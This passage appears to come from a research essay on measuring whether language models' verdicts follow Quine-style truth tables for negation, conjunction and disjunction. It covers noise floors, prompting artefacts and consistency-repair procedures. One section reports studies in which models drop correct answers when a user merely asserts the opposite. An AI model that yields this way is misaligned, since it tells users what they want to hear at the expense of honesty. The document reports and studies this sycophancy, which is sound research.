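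Another method is to read the probabilities that the network gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token, which takes one query instead of a hundred samples. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, tried this on a small open model. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, the model put nearly all the probability on one answer, and changing which label stood for which answer altered several of the results. A reading of 99.9% may therefore show only that training has made the model pick labels decisively. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities also misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final label reflects only the reasoning it wrote on that run.

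The tester can instead let the model answer in its own words and sort the replies afterwards. *Look at the Text* (2024) found such answers more robust than first-token readings. In Huang's version, a second model sorted each reply by the course of action chosen, with a separate category for replies without a clear commitment. Sorters from two different model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, but deciding which of two actions a reply favours is probably easier than telling "I don't know" from "that makes no sense". Free text is especially useful here because it lets a model object to a statement without the tester first suggesting that it might.

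To learn how firm a verdict is, the tester has to ask the same question many times and record the share of each verdict. Repetition takes more computation and measures firmness only at the chosen settings. At a temperature of zero, the verdicts may hardly vary even when the model was close to answering differently.

### Offering a third answer

A tester could record suspended judgment by adding "unknown" to the list of labels. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three commercial models in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. The models had to judge whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, and every problem had a definite answer. With "Unknown" on the list, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

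The wording of the option made surprisingly little difference. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" attracted about as many answers as "Unknown". So did "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which shifted the rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". These models seem to have used any third label to avoid committing to an answer. A tester therefore can't assume that an answer of "neither" marks a statement as neither true nor false rather than as unknown.

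Ling and colleagues removed the extra option from the problems on which the models had abstained. The models then got about 66% right, and Ling and colleagues conclude that they could have answered all along. This is only partly convincing, because a model that knew the answer to a third of the problems and guessed the rest would score about the same. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable. But the effect was consistent across runs. The models chose "Unknown" in all three repeat runs on 66.1% of these problems, compared with 8.2% if each run had been independent. The effect was much weaker in the larger models of the one family tested at several sizes.

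The number of suspended verdicts in a table depends partly on how the tester asks for verdicts. The tester could measure this effect by listing a third option for some questions and asking for free-text answers to others.

### Why the questions need separate conversations

If a model's earlier answers to A and B are in its context, it can work out "A and B" from them, just as Filbry and colleagues' models could subtract an earlier forecast from 100%. The tester then learns that the model can apply the rule for "and", but not whether its answers would follow that rule if each question were asked separately.

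Earlier answers can also distort later ones, in people as well as in models. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked the same question about Al Gore first.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect in 22 models whose weights anyone can download. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. Switching the inserted answer changed the probability of "yes" to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. The direction of the change also varied. In one model, the second answer moved the same way as the first in 12% of pairs when the instructions described a survey respondent,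 and in 81% when they described a helpful assistant. A tester who asked the questions in a single conversation therefore could not tell in advance whether doing so would make a model look more or less consistent.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate, from a model's internal state, the probability it assigned to a sentence being true. In some of their tests on small, older models, an unrelated or scrambled sentence shifted this estimate about as much as a relevant premise did.

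Earlier conversation often helps a model answer, as when a user asks "and what about the other one?" *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) estimates that 44.7% of answers change materially when a model sees only the user's last message, and the answers with the full conversation scored higher on average. But someone testing verdicts wants the model to answer without that context, and should also switch off any feature that carries memories between chats.

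### How often a model repeats itself

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from marketing and management articles and asked ChatGPT ten times, with the same prompt, whether each was true. They did this with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and compared the answers with the published findings.

| Answers to ten identical prompts | 2024 | 2025 |
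|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All ten incorrect | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some of each | 19.8% | 13.2% |

ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times for 80.2% of the hypotheses in 2024 and 86.8% in 2025. SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times* reports about 73% consistency, but that is the share ChatGPT answered correctly all ten times. It leaves out the 13.9% that ChatGPT got wrong every time.

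In 2025 ChatGPT recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses as false. Cicek and colleagues see this as a tendency to confirm whatever the user says. ChatGPT could also be guessing sensibly, since anyone who knew only that journals mostly publish supported hypotheses would answer "true" every time.

The instability was very uneven. If all the hypotheses had been equally unstable, the 2025 figure would mean that ChatGPT gave its usual answer 98.6% of the time, because 0.986¹⁰ is about 0.868. Fewer than one hypothesis in a million would then get five answers of each kind, but SciTechDaily quotes Cicek as saying that several did. Most hypotheses must therefore have been almost perfectly stable, while the answers to a few were split almost evenly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern when two older OpenAI models compared pairs of responses. Their verdicts changed about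 14% of the time on average, but each model always gave the same verdict on 8 to 10 of the 29 questions and changed its verdict more than 20% of the time on 8 others.

Newer models answer a repeated question more consistently, at least on standard tests. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran nine benchmarks five times on seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two runs of the same question agreed 96.9% of the time through the API, the connection that programmers use, and 94.8% through the chat page. On the chat page, agreement ranged from 90.9% for GPT 5.4 Thinking to 97.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures probably overstate the models' consistency, because two different wrong answers count as agreement and many of the questions were easy for them.

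*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) instead reports the share of five runs that matched the model's most common judgement. The average was 90.0% for GPT-5, 94.7% for GPT-5.2 and 96.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, on fewer than twenty items each. A fair coin would average about 69%, since one side must come up at least three times in five flips.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer much more often than repeating it does. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), eight models repeated their choices between competing values 91.7% to 98.6% of the time at a temperature of zero. When the same dilemma was set in a different story, 31% to 43% of the choices changed. A compound statement is always worded differently from its components, so a tester who allows only for variation between exact repetitions may attribute to "and" or "not" a change that any rewording would have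 caused.

### What happens when a user objects

Morton's deviants persist in their verdicts. Testing whether a model would do the same requires arguing with it, but models also change their answers when a user offers no argument. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, while confident false claims changed 15% to 34%.

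Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied eleven frontier models. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. The control omitted only the user's line, so that they could subtract the changes caused by asking twice. On 240 short moral stories, the result depended heavily on what the user wrote. A fairly confident statement of the opposite opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than the control did, while a mild challenge that stated no opinion changed it only 4.7 points more often. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposite opinion.

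The opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where a model's repeated answers were clearly split than where they had all agreed. Claude Opus 5 was an exception and did not change its verdicts in either case. Repeating a question before any argument begins therefore gives a tester some indication of whether the verdict will persist, although some models also abandoned verdicts they had given 21 times out of 21.

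A model may change its answer when challenged because it has found a reason to or because it simply gives in. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and when presented with an opposing opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. If a model drops a strange verdict on "A or not A" when challenged, the tester needs to check which of these happened. In any case, the first set of verdicts should come from conversations without follow-up questions.

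### The noise floor

Suppose that a model usually says yes to A and no to "not A", and that it gives its usual answer 90% of the time in each case. The questions come in separate conversations, and chance affects them independently. The two answers are opposite when both are usual or both are unusual, which has probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The model's usual answers follow the truth table for "not" perfectly, but chance alone will make 18% of the pairs appear to break it. We can call this rate the noise floor.

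A conjunction involves three answers, and its noise floor depends on what the usual answers are. Suppose the model usually says yes to A, no to B and no to "A and B". It says yes to both components with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Its answers fit the classical table if it then says yes to the compound, or if it says no to the compound in all other cases:

0.09 × 0.1 + 0.91 × 0.9 = 0.828.

The same calculation produces these rates of fit for other usual answers and for a model that gives its usual answer 98% of the time.

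| Usual answer to A | Usual answer to B | Usual answer to "A and B" | Fit at 90% | Fit at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 75% | 94% |
| yes | no | no | 83% | 96% |
| no | no | no | 89% | 98% |

The model's usual answers are correct in every row, but a tester who saw the 90% column might conclude that it has trouble with "and" when both components are true. The 98% column is closer to the models that Wang and colleagues tested. If all questions were equally stable, a model whose answers agree across two runs 96.9% of the time would give its usual answer about 98.4% of the time.

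But some questions get more stable answers than others, so the tester has to measure the variation for each statement instead of calculating the noise floor from an average. Suppose a model always gives the same answer on eight statements out of ten and picks "yes" or "no" with equal chance on the other two. It still gives its usual answer 90% of the time on average. If "not A" is always as stable as A, the answers will be opposite in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of pairs, and the noise floor is 10% instead of 18%. Repeating the questions also can't reveal a bias towards one label, because a model that always says "no" gives the same answer every time.

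### Estimating a verdict table

No published study seems to have estimated a full verdict table for a language model. The following procedure illustrates how someone could do it, and all its numbers are invented.

A test could use 100 pairs of short statements. In some pairs the statements should be unrelated, and in others they should exclude each other, like "mouse" and "chipmunk" in Quine's dark house. Many of the statements should be ones that the model gets wrong or is unsure about. For each pair, the tester puts A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" to the model 20 times each, in several wordings, which makes 8,000 separate conversations. The model answers in free text, and a second model sorts the replies into assent, dissent, suspension and objections to the statement itself, without seeing the replies to related statements.

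The next step is to find the usual verdict on each component from ten of its runs, requiring perhaps eight of the ten to agree. The other ten runs show how firm that verdict is, since some components will have reached eight by luck. A component that draws five assents and five dissents has no usual verdict. It needs its own group, separate from the suspensions, because the model never declined to answer.

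The remaining pairs fall into the nine rows of Quine's table. For each row, one can count how often the model gives each verdict on the compound. If the model assents to A and suspends on B, for example, Quine's table requires suspension on "A and B", and the model might suspend in 90% of cases and dissent in 10%.

That count doesn't yet show whether the verdicts on the components settle the verdict on the compound. For this the tester can compare two rates of agreement. Write *qᵢ*(*v*) for the share of runs in which compound *i* receives verdict *v*. Two runs of the same compound agree with probability

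Σᵥ *qᵢ*(*v*)²,

and runs of two different compounds *i* and *j* from the same row agree with probability

Σᵥ *qᵢ*(*v*) × *qⱼ*(*v*).

The tester averages the first over all the compounds in the row and the second over all the pairs of compounds. With only 20 runs, counting matches between different runs is better than squaring the shares. If the component verdicts determine the verdict on a compound, it should make little difference whether the tester repeats one compound or moves to another in the same row.

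Suppose that every compound in the row for assent and suspension draws 90% suspension and 10% dissent. Two answers then agree 82% of the time, whether they are to the same compound or to different ones. Suppose also that, in the row where the model suspends on both components, half the compounds resemble "It is a mouse and it is a chipmunk" and draw 90% dissent and 10% suspension. The other half resemble "It is a mouse and it is in the kitchen" and draw 90% suspension and 10% dissent. Repeating one compound still gives 82% agreement, but two compounds of different kinds agree only 18% of the time, so the average over all pairs falls to about 50%.

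We should expect a gap that large in a blind cell, but in any other row it would be evidence that the model has no verdict function for "and". Small gaps need more care, because they can also arise when the model's most frequent verdict is the same for every compound but it gives that verdict more consistently for some compounds than for others. For example, if the model always suspended judgment on half the compounds in a row and did so 80% of the time on the other half, the two rates would be 84% and about 82%.

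## Negation: whether a model that affirms a statement denies its opposite

Among Quine's verdict tables, only the one for "not" has no blind cell, so it gives a tester the cleanest check. If *v*(A) stands for the verdict on A, the table amounts to a mapping N:

N(assent) = dissent, N(suspension) = suspension, N(dissent) = assent.

A model is negation-consistent about A if *v*(not A) = N(*v*(A)). Three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts satisfy this equation.

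| | Assent to "not A" | Suspension on "not A" | Dissent from "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assent to A** | assent to both | suspension on one side | consistent |
| **Suspension on A** | suspension on one side | consistent | suspension on one side |
| **Dissent from A** | consistent | suspension on one side | dissent from both |

Affirming both a statement and its negation is the hardest violation to excuse, and the model did this when it called an albatross an organism and also not an organism. Rejecting both can be sensible. If half the lights in a house are on, many people would reject both "The lights are on" and "The lights are not on". Suspending judgment on only one of the two may be a mistake, although an intuitionist can have reasons for it.

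A model that picked among the three verdicts at random would be consistent a third of the time. One that suspended judgment on everything, like the first of Berger's speakers, would always be consistent. A high rate of consistency therefore means little if, in most of the consistent pairs, the model suspended judgment on both statements.

### Testing the mapping on formulas

The experiment closest to a test of the whole mapping comes from Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Guided Decoding with Proof-Driven Disambiguation for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*. They used FOLIO, a benchmark in which each hypothesis comes with a short story that serves as its premises. The correct label is True if the hypothesis follows from the premises, False if its negation does, and Unknown if neither does. As long as the premises don't contradict each other, the correct labels for a hypothesis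 and its negation always fit the mapping. (Contradictory premises would entail both, by explosion.)

FOLIO also translates its stories and hypotheses into formulas of first-order logic, and Huang and colleagues gave the models these formulas instead of the English. To negate a hypothesis, they put "NOT:" in front of it and explained in the prompt that the prefix negates everything after it. They ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 204 hypotheses, at a temperature of zero and without written reasoning. Their procedure looks for inconsistent pairs and repairs them:

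1. The model labels the hypothesis H and, in another call, "NOT: H". If one label is True and the other False, the procedure returns the label for H and stops.
2. For each side that the model labelled Unknown, a new prompt tells it about that earlier answer and asks it to evaluate the same formulas again.
3. If one side now has a definite label and the other is still Unknown, the procedure keeps the definite label and works out the other from the mapping.
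4. If both sides are still Unknown, the model answers yes or no to whether the premises entail H, and then to whether they entail "NOT: H". One yes and one no settle the label. Any other combination leaves it Unknown.
5. If both sides have definite labels that clash, a last prompt shows the model its two answers and asks for a final label.

Huang and colleagues don't report how often the two models broke the mapping, but the number of calls limits how often they could have. Only a pair that starts as Unknown on both sides can use all six calls, and such a pair fits the mapping. GPT-5.2 used six calls on 54% of the hypotheses and averaged 4.36 calls overall. Every broken pair needs at least three calls, so at most about 20% of the hypotheses could have had broken pairs. Claude used six calls on 61% and averaged 4.91, so its maximum is 39%. The true rates could be much lower, because some pairs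 that started as Unknown on both sides may have finished in four or five calls.

| | Accuracy | Unknown answers | Unknown when the premises settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single call | 63.7% | 57.4% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with repair | 68.1% | 53.9% | 36.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single call | 42.2% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with repair | 49.0% | 58.8% | 53.3% |

The repair raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.4 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 7.4) and Claude's by 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 10.3). Claude's gain was 14 hypotheses out of 204. The team's conference version, *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, reports it as 6.8 points because of rounding. A program that always answered "Unknown" would have scored about 34%.

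Most of the consistency in these results comes from the models suspending judgment. After the repair, GPT-5.2 still answered "Unknown" to 110 hypotheses, although the premises determined the truth value of 49 of them. Claude did so for 120, of which the premises determined 72. In those cases the model answered "Unknown" to both the hypothesis and its negation, so its answers satisfied the mapping even though both were wrong.

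The yes-or-no questions in step 4 contributed very little. The procedure as described can return "Unknown" only after six calls, and the share of hypotheses that used six calls is almost the same as the share that ended as Unknown. So those questions settled at most one hypothesis for GPT-5.2 and about five for Claude. Nearly all the improvement must have come from asking again and applying the mapping.

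### Whether a repair reveals the verdict or replaces it

Changing either verdict can repair any inconsistent pair. Suppose a model answers "Unknown" to H and "True" to "NOT: H". Changing the first answer to "False" or the second to "Unknown" would fit the mapping, so the mapping reveals the inconsistency but doesn't determine which verdict to change. Huang and colleagues' procedure keeps the definite answer, which suits a benchmark where models answer "Unknown" too often. Someone building a medical chatbot might prefer to change it to "Unknown".

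Claude's repaired answers were better than guesses, though. The procedure changed 34 of them, and the reported percentages imply that every change was from Unknown to a definite label. Unknown had been correct in eight of these cases. In the other 26, the new label was right 22 times, whereas guessing between the two definite labels would average 13. Claude could evidently work out many of the answers it had first marked Unknown.

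Those answers may not have been the model's verdicts all along. The prompt in step 2 tells the model that it answered "Unknown" and asks it to think again, and models often change an answer merely because a user questions it. As a safeguard, Huang and colleagues say the model must quote a premise to support any definite label, but the prompts they printed ask for a quotation only if the model still answers "Unknown". They also compare the full procedure mainly with a single call, which doesn't separate the effect of the negated question from the effect of asking again. Extra calls alone may not raise the score, since an early variant with three calls per hypothesis scored 63.2% on 500 training examples, the same as a single call.

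In one of the paper's examples, a single hypothesis received all three labels at a temperature of zero, which shows how hard it can be to say what the model's verdict was. Asked once whether the premises entail that the Picuris Mountains are in New Mexico, GPT-5.2 answered "True". When the repair procedure repeated the question, the model answered "Unknown" and labelled the negation "True". The procedure then applied the mapping and returned "False".

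Huang and colleagues present this as a corrected error because FOLIO labels the hypothesis False, but that label is doubtful. According to the story, the mountains are in New Mexico or Texas, yet FOLIO labels "in New Mexico" False and "in Texas" Unknown. If the premises ruled out New Mexico, "in Texas" would have to be True. At least one label is therefore wrong, unless the formulas differ from the English.

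Only the answers from step 1 are evidence of whether a model has a verdict function for "not", because the procedure makes repaired pairs follow the mapping.

### False facts in place of negations

A model can also fail a test of negation in which no statement contains a word like "not". *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) uses facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In most of its tests, the "negation" of a fact is the same statement with a false object. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" might be paired with "Sydney is the capital of Australia", and the model should accept the first and reject the second.

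Before extra training, the models' consistency scores on these pairs ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. In a test with no supporting facts in the prompt, the model scored 0.03. Answering each statement by coin toss would score about 0.5, so the model presumably gave the same answer to both statements in nearly every pair. GPT-4o scored 0.91, and 0.98 with additional instructions.

These scores are weaker evidence of how a model handles "not" than they seem, because the pairs mostly test whether it knows the facts or can find them in the prompt. Two statements that name different capitals for a country can't both be true, but both can be false. A model that believed Australia's capital was Melbourne would reject both Canberra and Sydney, and Ghosh and colleagues' measure would count it as inconsistent even though its beliefs were consistent. With other relations, a model can accept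 both statements without contradicting itself. Someone who wrongly thinks that an actor appeared in a certain film can also accept, correctly, that she appeared in another. Ghosh and colleagues also used worded negations in a further test with FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking, and that design is closer to Quine's table.

### When the trouble is the English

The "NOT:" prefix avoids an ambiguity in ordinary English. "The shop isn't open because it's Sunday" can mean that the shop is closed because it's Sunday, or that it is open for some other reason. The two readings differ in the negation's scope, which is the part of the sentence it applies to. If a tester makes "not A" by adding "not" to a long sentence, a model may apply the "not" to only part of it. Its verdicts on A and "not A" will then look inconsistent, although the two sentences it judged aren't opposites.

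Models are not fully reliable at finding the scope of a negation. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, showed models worked examples and then had them identify negating expressions and their scope. The models succeeded only partly, and their difficulty with scope depended on the answer format. Part of the measured difficulty therefore comes from reporting the scope, which a model may do badly even when it has understood the sentence.

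The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed dramatically between negation by prefix, as in "unlikely", and negation by the separate word "not", even when the content had the same meaning. Testers should also be careful with prefixes because "unhappy" is stronger than "not happy". A person in an ordinary mood may be neither happy nor unhappy, so a model that denies both has made no mistake.

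Negation seems to have little effect on some models' verdicts. The same work cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. A model that ignores the word "not" will give A and "not A" the same verdict. It will therefore assent to both or dissent from both when it is confident, but will look consistent when it suspends judgment.

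Double negation applies the mapping twice, and N(N(*v*)) = *v*, so "not not A" should receive the same verdict as A. A model that misses one "not" will give the opposite verdict. A model could therefore handle a single "not" correctly and still make the many errors that Gu and Chen found with double negations. This problem remains even with the formulas in the FOLIO experiment, because putting "NOT:" in front of a hypothesis that already begins with a negation creates a double negation.

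A model that understands "not" can also give the same answer to a statement and its opposite because it tends to say "yes" or tends to say "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* put each of 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models in several forms, including "Do you agree that …?" and "Do you disagree that …?". Llama-3.1-8B answered yes to 2,279 of the "agree" questions and 2,004 of the "disagree" questions. Those 4,283 yeses exceed the number of questions by 889, so at least 889 questions (26%) got a yes in both forms.

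The same subtraction gives a minimum of 20% for Mistral Small, 28% for Gemma 2 27B and 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o's two totals nearly balance, but balanced totals can hide double yeses and double noes that cancel out. These results fit poorly with the study's conclusion that the models lean towards the word "no" regardless of what it means. That lean should produce double noes, but four of the five models gave more double yeses than double noes.

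Some of these clashes will be due to chance, since the models ran at a temperature of 1. Others may come from an ambiguity in "yes". Asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", a person might say "Yes, it's valid". A one-word answer doesn't show whether a model used "yes" this way or contradicted itself, but a full sentence usually would.

Varying the wording helps separate these causes. A tester can put the negation as "A is not so", "It is not the case that A" and "Is it false that A?", and sometimes ask for the answer in a full sentence. If the clash appears with only one of these wordings, the cause is probably how the model handles that wording. If it appears with all of them, and is larger than repetition alone would produce, it is better evidence that the model's verdicts don't follow the truth table for "not".

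### An argument that contradiction is unavoidable

Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that models built to predict text are bound to contradict themselves. They call an answer a strong hallucination if it couldn't be right whatever the facts were. More exactly, a model strongly hallucinates that *p* if the probability it gives *p*, given its evidence, is far from every probability that a coherent distribution could give *p* in any possible state of the world.

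They illustrate this by asking Llama 2 whether "A young girl rides her bike" entails "This little girl is riding her bike". They told it to answer "entailment" if the second sentence couldn't be false when the first was true. The model correctly answered that the second sentence couldn't be false, but then labeled the pair "neutral", even though "entailment" followed from the rule and its own first answer.

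Their proof starts from the fact that a language model's probabilities belong to strings of words. Let μ be the model's distribution over strings, φ a sentence and ¬φ its negation. If the model gives any probability at all to other strings, then

μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) < 1.

But one of the two sentences must be true, so a coherent distribution P over what sentences express requires

P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1.

The model's distribution therefore differs from every coherent one. A second argument is that every logical truth should have probability 1, but a distribution over strings can give probability 1 to at most one string. There are many logical truths, since every sentence Q gives one of the form "not (Q and not Q)". Asher and Bhar add that the probability of a chain of deductions falls with each step, and conclude that a model will eventually make a logical error if it keeps reasoning.

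The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that a model's verdicts will clash, because the probability that a model writes a sentence is different from its confidence that the sentence is true. A model may be very unlikely to write "Canberra is the capital of Australia" next because it could write so many other things, including "Australia's capital is Canberra". When a tester asks about φ and about ¬φ in separate conversations, the relevant numbers are the probabilities of "yes" after each question. These two probabilities can add up to 1 without contradicting the proof. The argument about chains has the same weakness, since a long proof has a low probability even if every alternative is another correct wording of it.

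A weaker claim survives. Nothing about next-token prediction forces the two answers to be opposites, so the model has to learn this or its developers have to impose it. Asher and Bhar propose to impose it. Their method takes the negation out of the sentence, has the model assess what remains, and then computes

μ(¬B | C) = 1 − μ(B | C),

where C is the context. If the model gives B a probability of 0.8, "not B" receives 0.2 and no clash is possible. They report accuracy gains of 13% and 91% on two sets of inference problems with negation, using a model fine-tuned only on sentences without it. As with the repair for FOLIO, the consistency comes from outside the model, which never gives a verdict on "not B" at all.

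*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes several attempts to train models so that the probabilities they give a fact and its negation add up to 1. Its own method builds logical constraints into the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce.

### How a network processes "not"

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined what eight models learn to do with negation when nobody imposes a rule. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" Each model repeated its answer under negation for 37% to 71% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

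These questions are open-ended, so the results don't translate directly into verdicts. A model that answers "Madrid" to the negated question might still dissent from "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". People also rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a typing error. But the open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Asher and Bhar's rule would have the opposite effect, making "Madrid" less probable as an answer to the negated question the more probable it is as the capital.

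Yoon and colleagues traced the reason inside four open models. When these models succeed, the negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer, while other parts keep supporting answers of the right kind, such as city names. Another set of units then promotes one particular answer of that kind, such as Paris. In one component of Gemma 3 12B, attention to the words that point to the original answer (here "Spain") fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. So the "not" had an effect even in the failures, but it was too weak to overcome a well-supported answer.

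This mechanism makes the original answer less likely and a favourite answer more likely. If the two are the same, the model is especially likely to repeat the original answer. The mechanism differs from both the truth table and the 1 − *p* rule, which would require the model to work out the original answer and then exclude it.

Yoon and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 12B to make a larger correction when its original answer was more confident. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on other kinds. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did about as well on these figures, but mostly by teaching the model a few stock replies. When the original answer was the model's most common reply to negated questions, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of answers that changed from 34% to 19%.

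## Conjunction and disjunction

Logicians call "A and B" a conjunction and its components conjuncts. "A or B" is a disjunction, and its components are disjuncts. Quine's tables for "and" and "or" have nine rows each, but the order of A and B makes no difference, so only six situations are distinct.

| Verdicts on the components | A model breaks the table for "and" if, on "A and B", it | A model breaks the table for "or" if, on "A or B", it |
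|---|---|---|
| assent to both | dissents or suspends | dissents or suspends |
| assent to one, suspension on the other | assents or dissents | dissents or suspends |
| assent to one, dissent from the other | assents or suspends | dissents or suspends |
| suspension on both (the blind cells) | assents | dissents |
| suspension on one, dissent from the other | assents or suspends | assents or dissents |
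| dissent from both | assents or suspends | assents or suspends |

A model contradicts itself if it denies that a hotel allows dogs but accepts that the hotel has a pool and allows dogs. It also contradicts itself if it accepts that the hotel has a pool but denies that the hotel has a pool or allows dogs. The other two outright contradictions are accepting both conjuncts while denying the conjunction, and denying both disjuncts while accepting the disjunction.

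The remaining violations involve suspending judgment, and some are milder than others. A model that accepts "it has a pool and allows dogs" but suspends judgment on "it allows dogs" has accepted a statement that implies the one it left open. It is milder to accept both conjuncts but suspend judgment on the conjunction, which is only a failure to combine them. This may even be justified, since two likely statements are less likely to be true together.

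Most published experiments let the model answer only yes or no, or pick from a list. They therefore test only the rows without suspension.

### Choosing between compound answers

*LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, using a multiple-choice test built from everyday questions. One question is where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are. Each question has four options, and each option joins two simple answers with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR, as in "local events AND social venues". An AND option is right if both answers are plausible, an OR option if at least one is, and a NEITHER/NOR option if both are implausible. In a quarter of the questions, the options mix the three operators.

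GPT-4o-mini wrote and filtered the simple answers, and a program combined them into 19,996 questions. The models had to reply with a single letter. The scores below are Macro-F1 scores on the half of the test set that people had checked. Macro-F1 averages a model's performance over the four answer letters, and here it is within about a point of the percentage correct. Guessing would score about 25.

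| Without worked examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 71.9 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| OR | 62.2 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 70.1 |
| NEITHER/NOR | 13.1 | 13.4 | 23.5 | 39.6 |
| Mixed | 41.8 | 53.0 | 60.9 | 61.8 |

The two Llama models did much worse than chance on NEITHER/NOR. This suggests they often ignored the negation rather than guessing, since a model that ignored it and chose the most plausible pair would score close to zero. For example, when asked where to buy a glass of wine, Llama 3.1 8B chose "neither licensed restaurant nor home kitchen".

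Three worked examples lowered the NEITHER/NOR score of Llama 3.1 8B to 6.1 and that of Llama 3.3 70B to 10.7. This weakens the objection that the models may have misunderstood the task because "neither a park nor a kitchen" is a strange reply to a question about where to buy wine. People got seven out of ten such questions right, although ten is a very small sample.

The answer key is a more serious problem. Annotators agreed with 96.4% of the OR labels and 89.2% of the AND labels, but only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR labels. A model with perfect judgment would therefore lose marks on NEITHER/NOR. Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.5 on those questions after training on the benchmark, which suggests that it had partly learned how the key was made. Still, errors in the key can't explain scores as low as 13.

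Junias and Pacheco also tested how well Llama 3.1 8B applies the operators, separately from whether it knows the facts. They told the model which simple answers were plausible and asked whether a pair of answers satisfied the operator, which is close to asking it to read a row of the truth table. It was right 69% of the time for AND, 59% for NEITHER/NOR and 52% for OR. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

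### Letting a program do the combining

In their later study, Junias and Pacheco never showed the model a compound. Their method has four steps:

1. A program splits the options into simple answers, such as "a marker" and "chalk" for the question about whiteboards.
2. For each simple answer, the model chooses between the hypothesis that it fits the question and the hypothesis that it doesn't.
3. The program reads the probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that the model gives to these two choices and computes a score, *s* = *p*₊ / (*p*₊ + *p*₋).
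4. The program labels each simple answer true or false so that exactly one of the four options comes out right under the truth tables. Among the labellings that achieve this, it picks the one that agrees best with the scores.

In symbols, if *y* is 1 for an answer labelled true and 0 for one labelled false, the program maximises the sum over all the simple answers of

*s* × *y* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *y*).

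Suppose the model gives scores of 0.9 for a marker, 0.8 for a dry-erase pen and 0.6 for chalk (invented numbers). Taken at face value, these scores make all three true, so "a marker AND a dry-erase pen" and "a marker AND chalk" would both be right. Only one option can be right, so the program has to go against at least one of these scores. Labelling chalk false lowers the total by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while labelling the pen false lowers it by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the program rejects chalk.

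For Llama 3.1 8B, Macro-F1 rose from 48.3 to 77.0. The 48.3 was the best result with ordinary prompts, and it came from a prompt that let the model reason before answering.

| Llama 3.1 8B | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | Mixed | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
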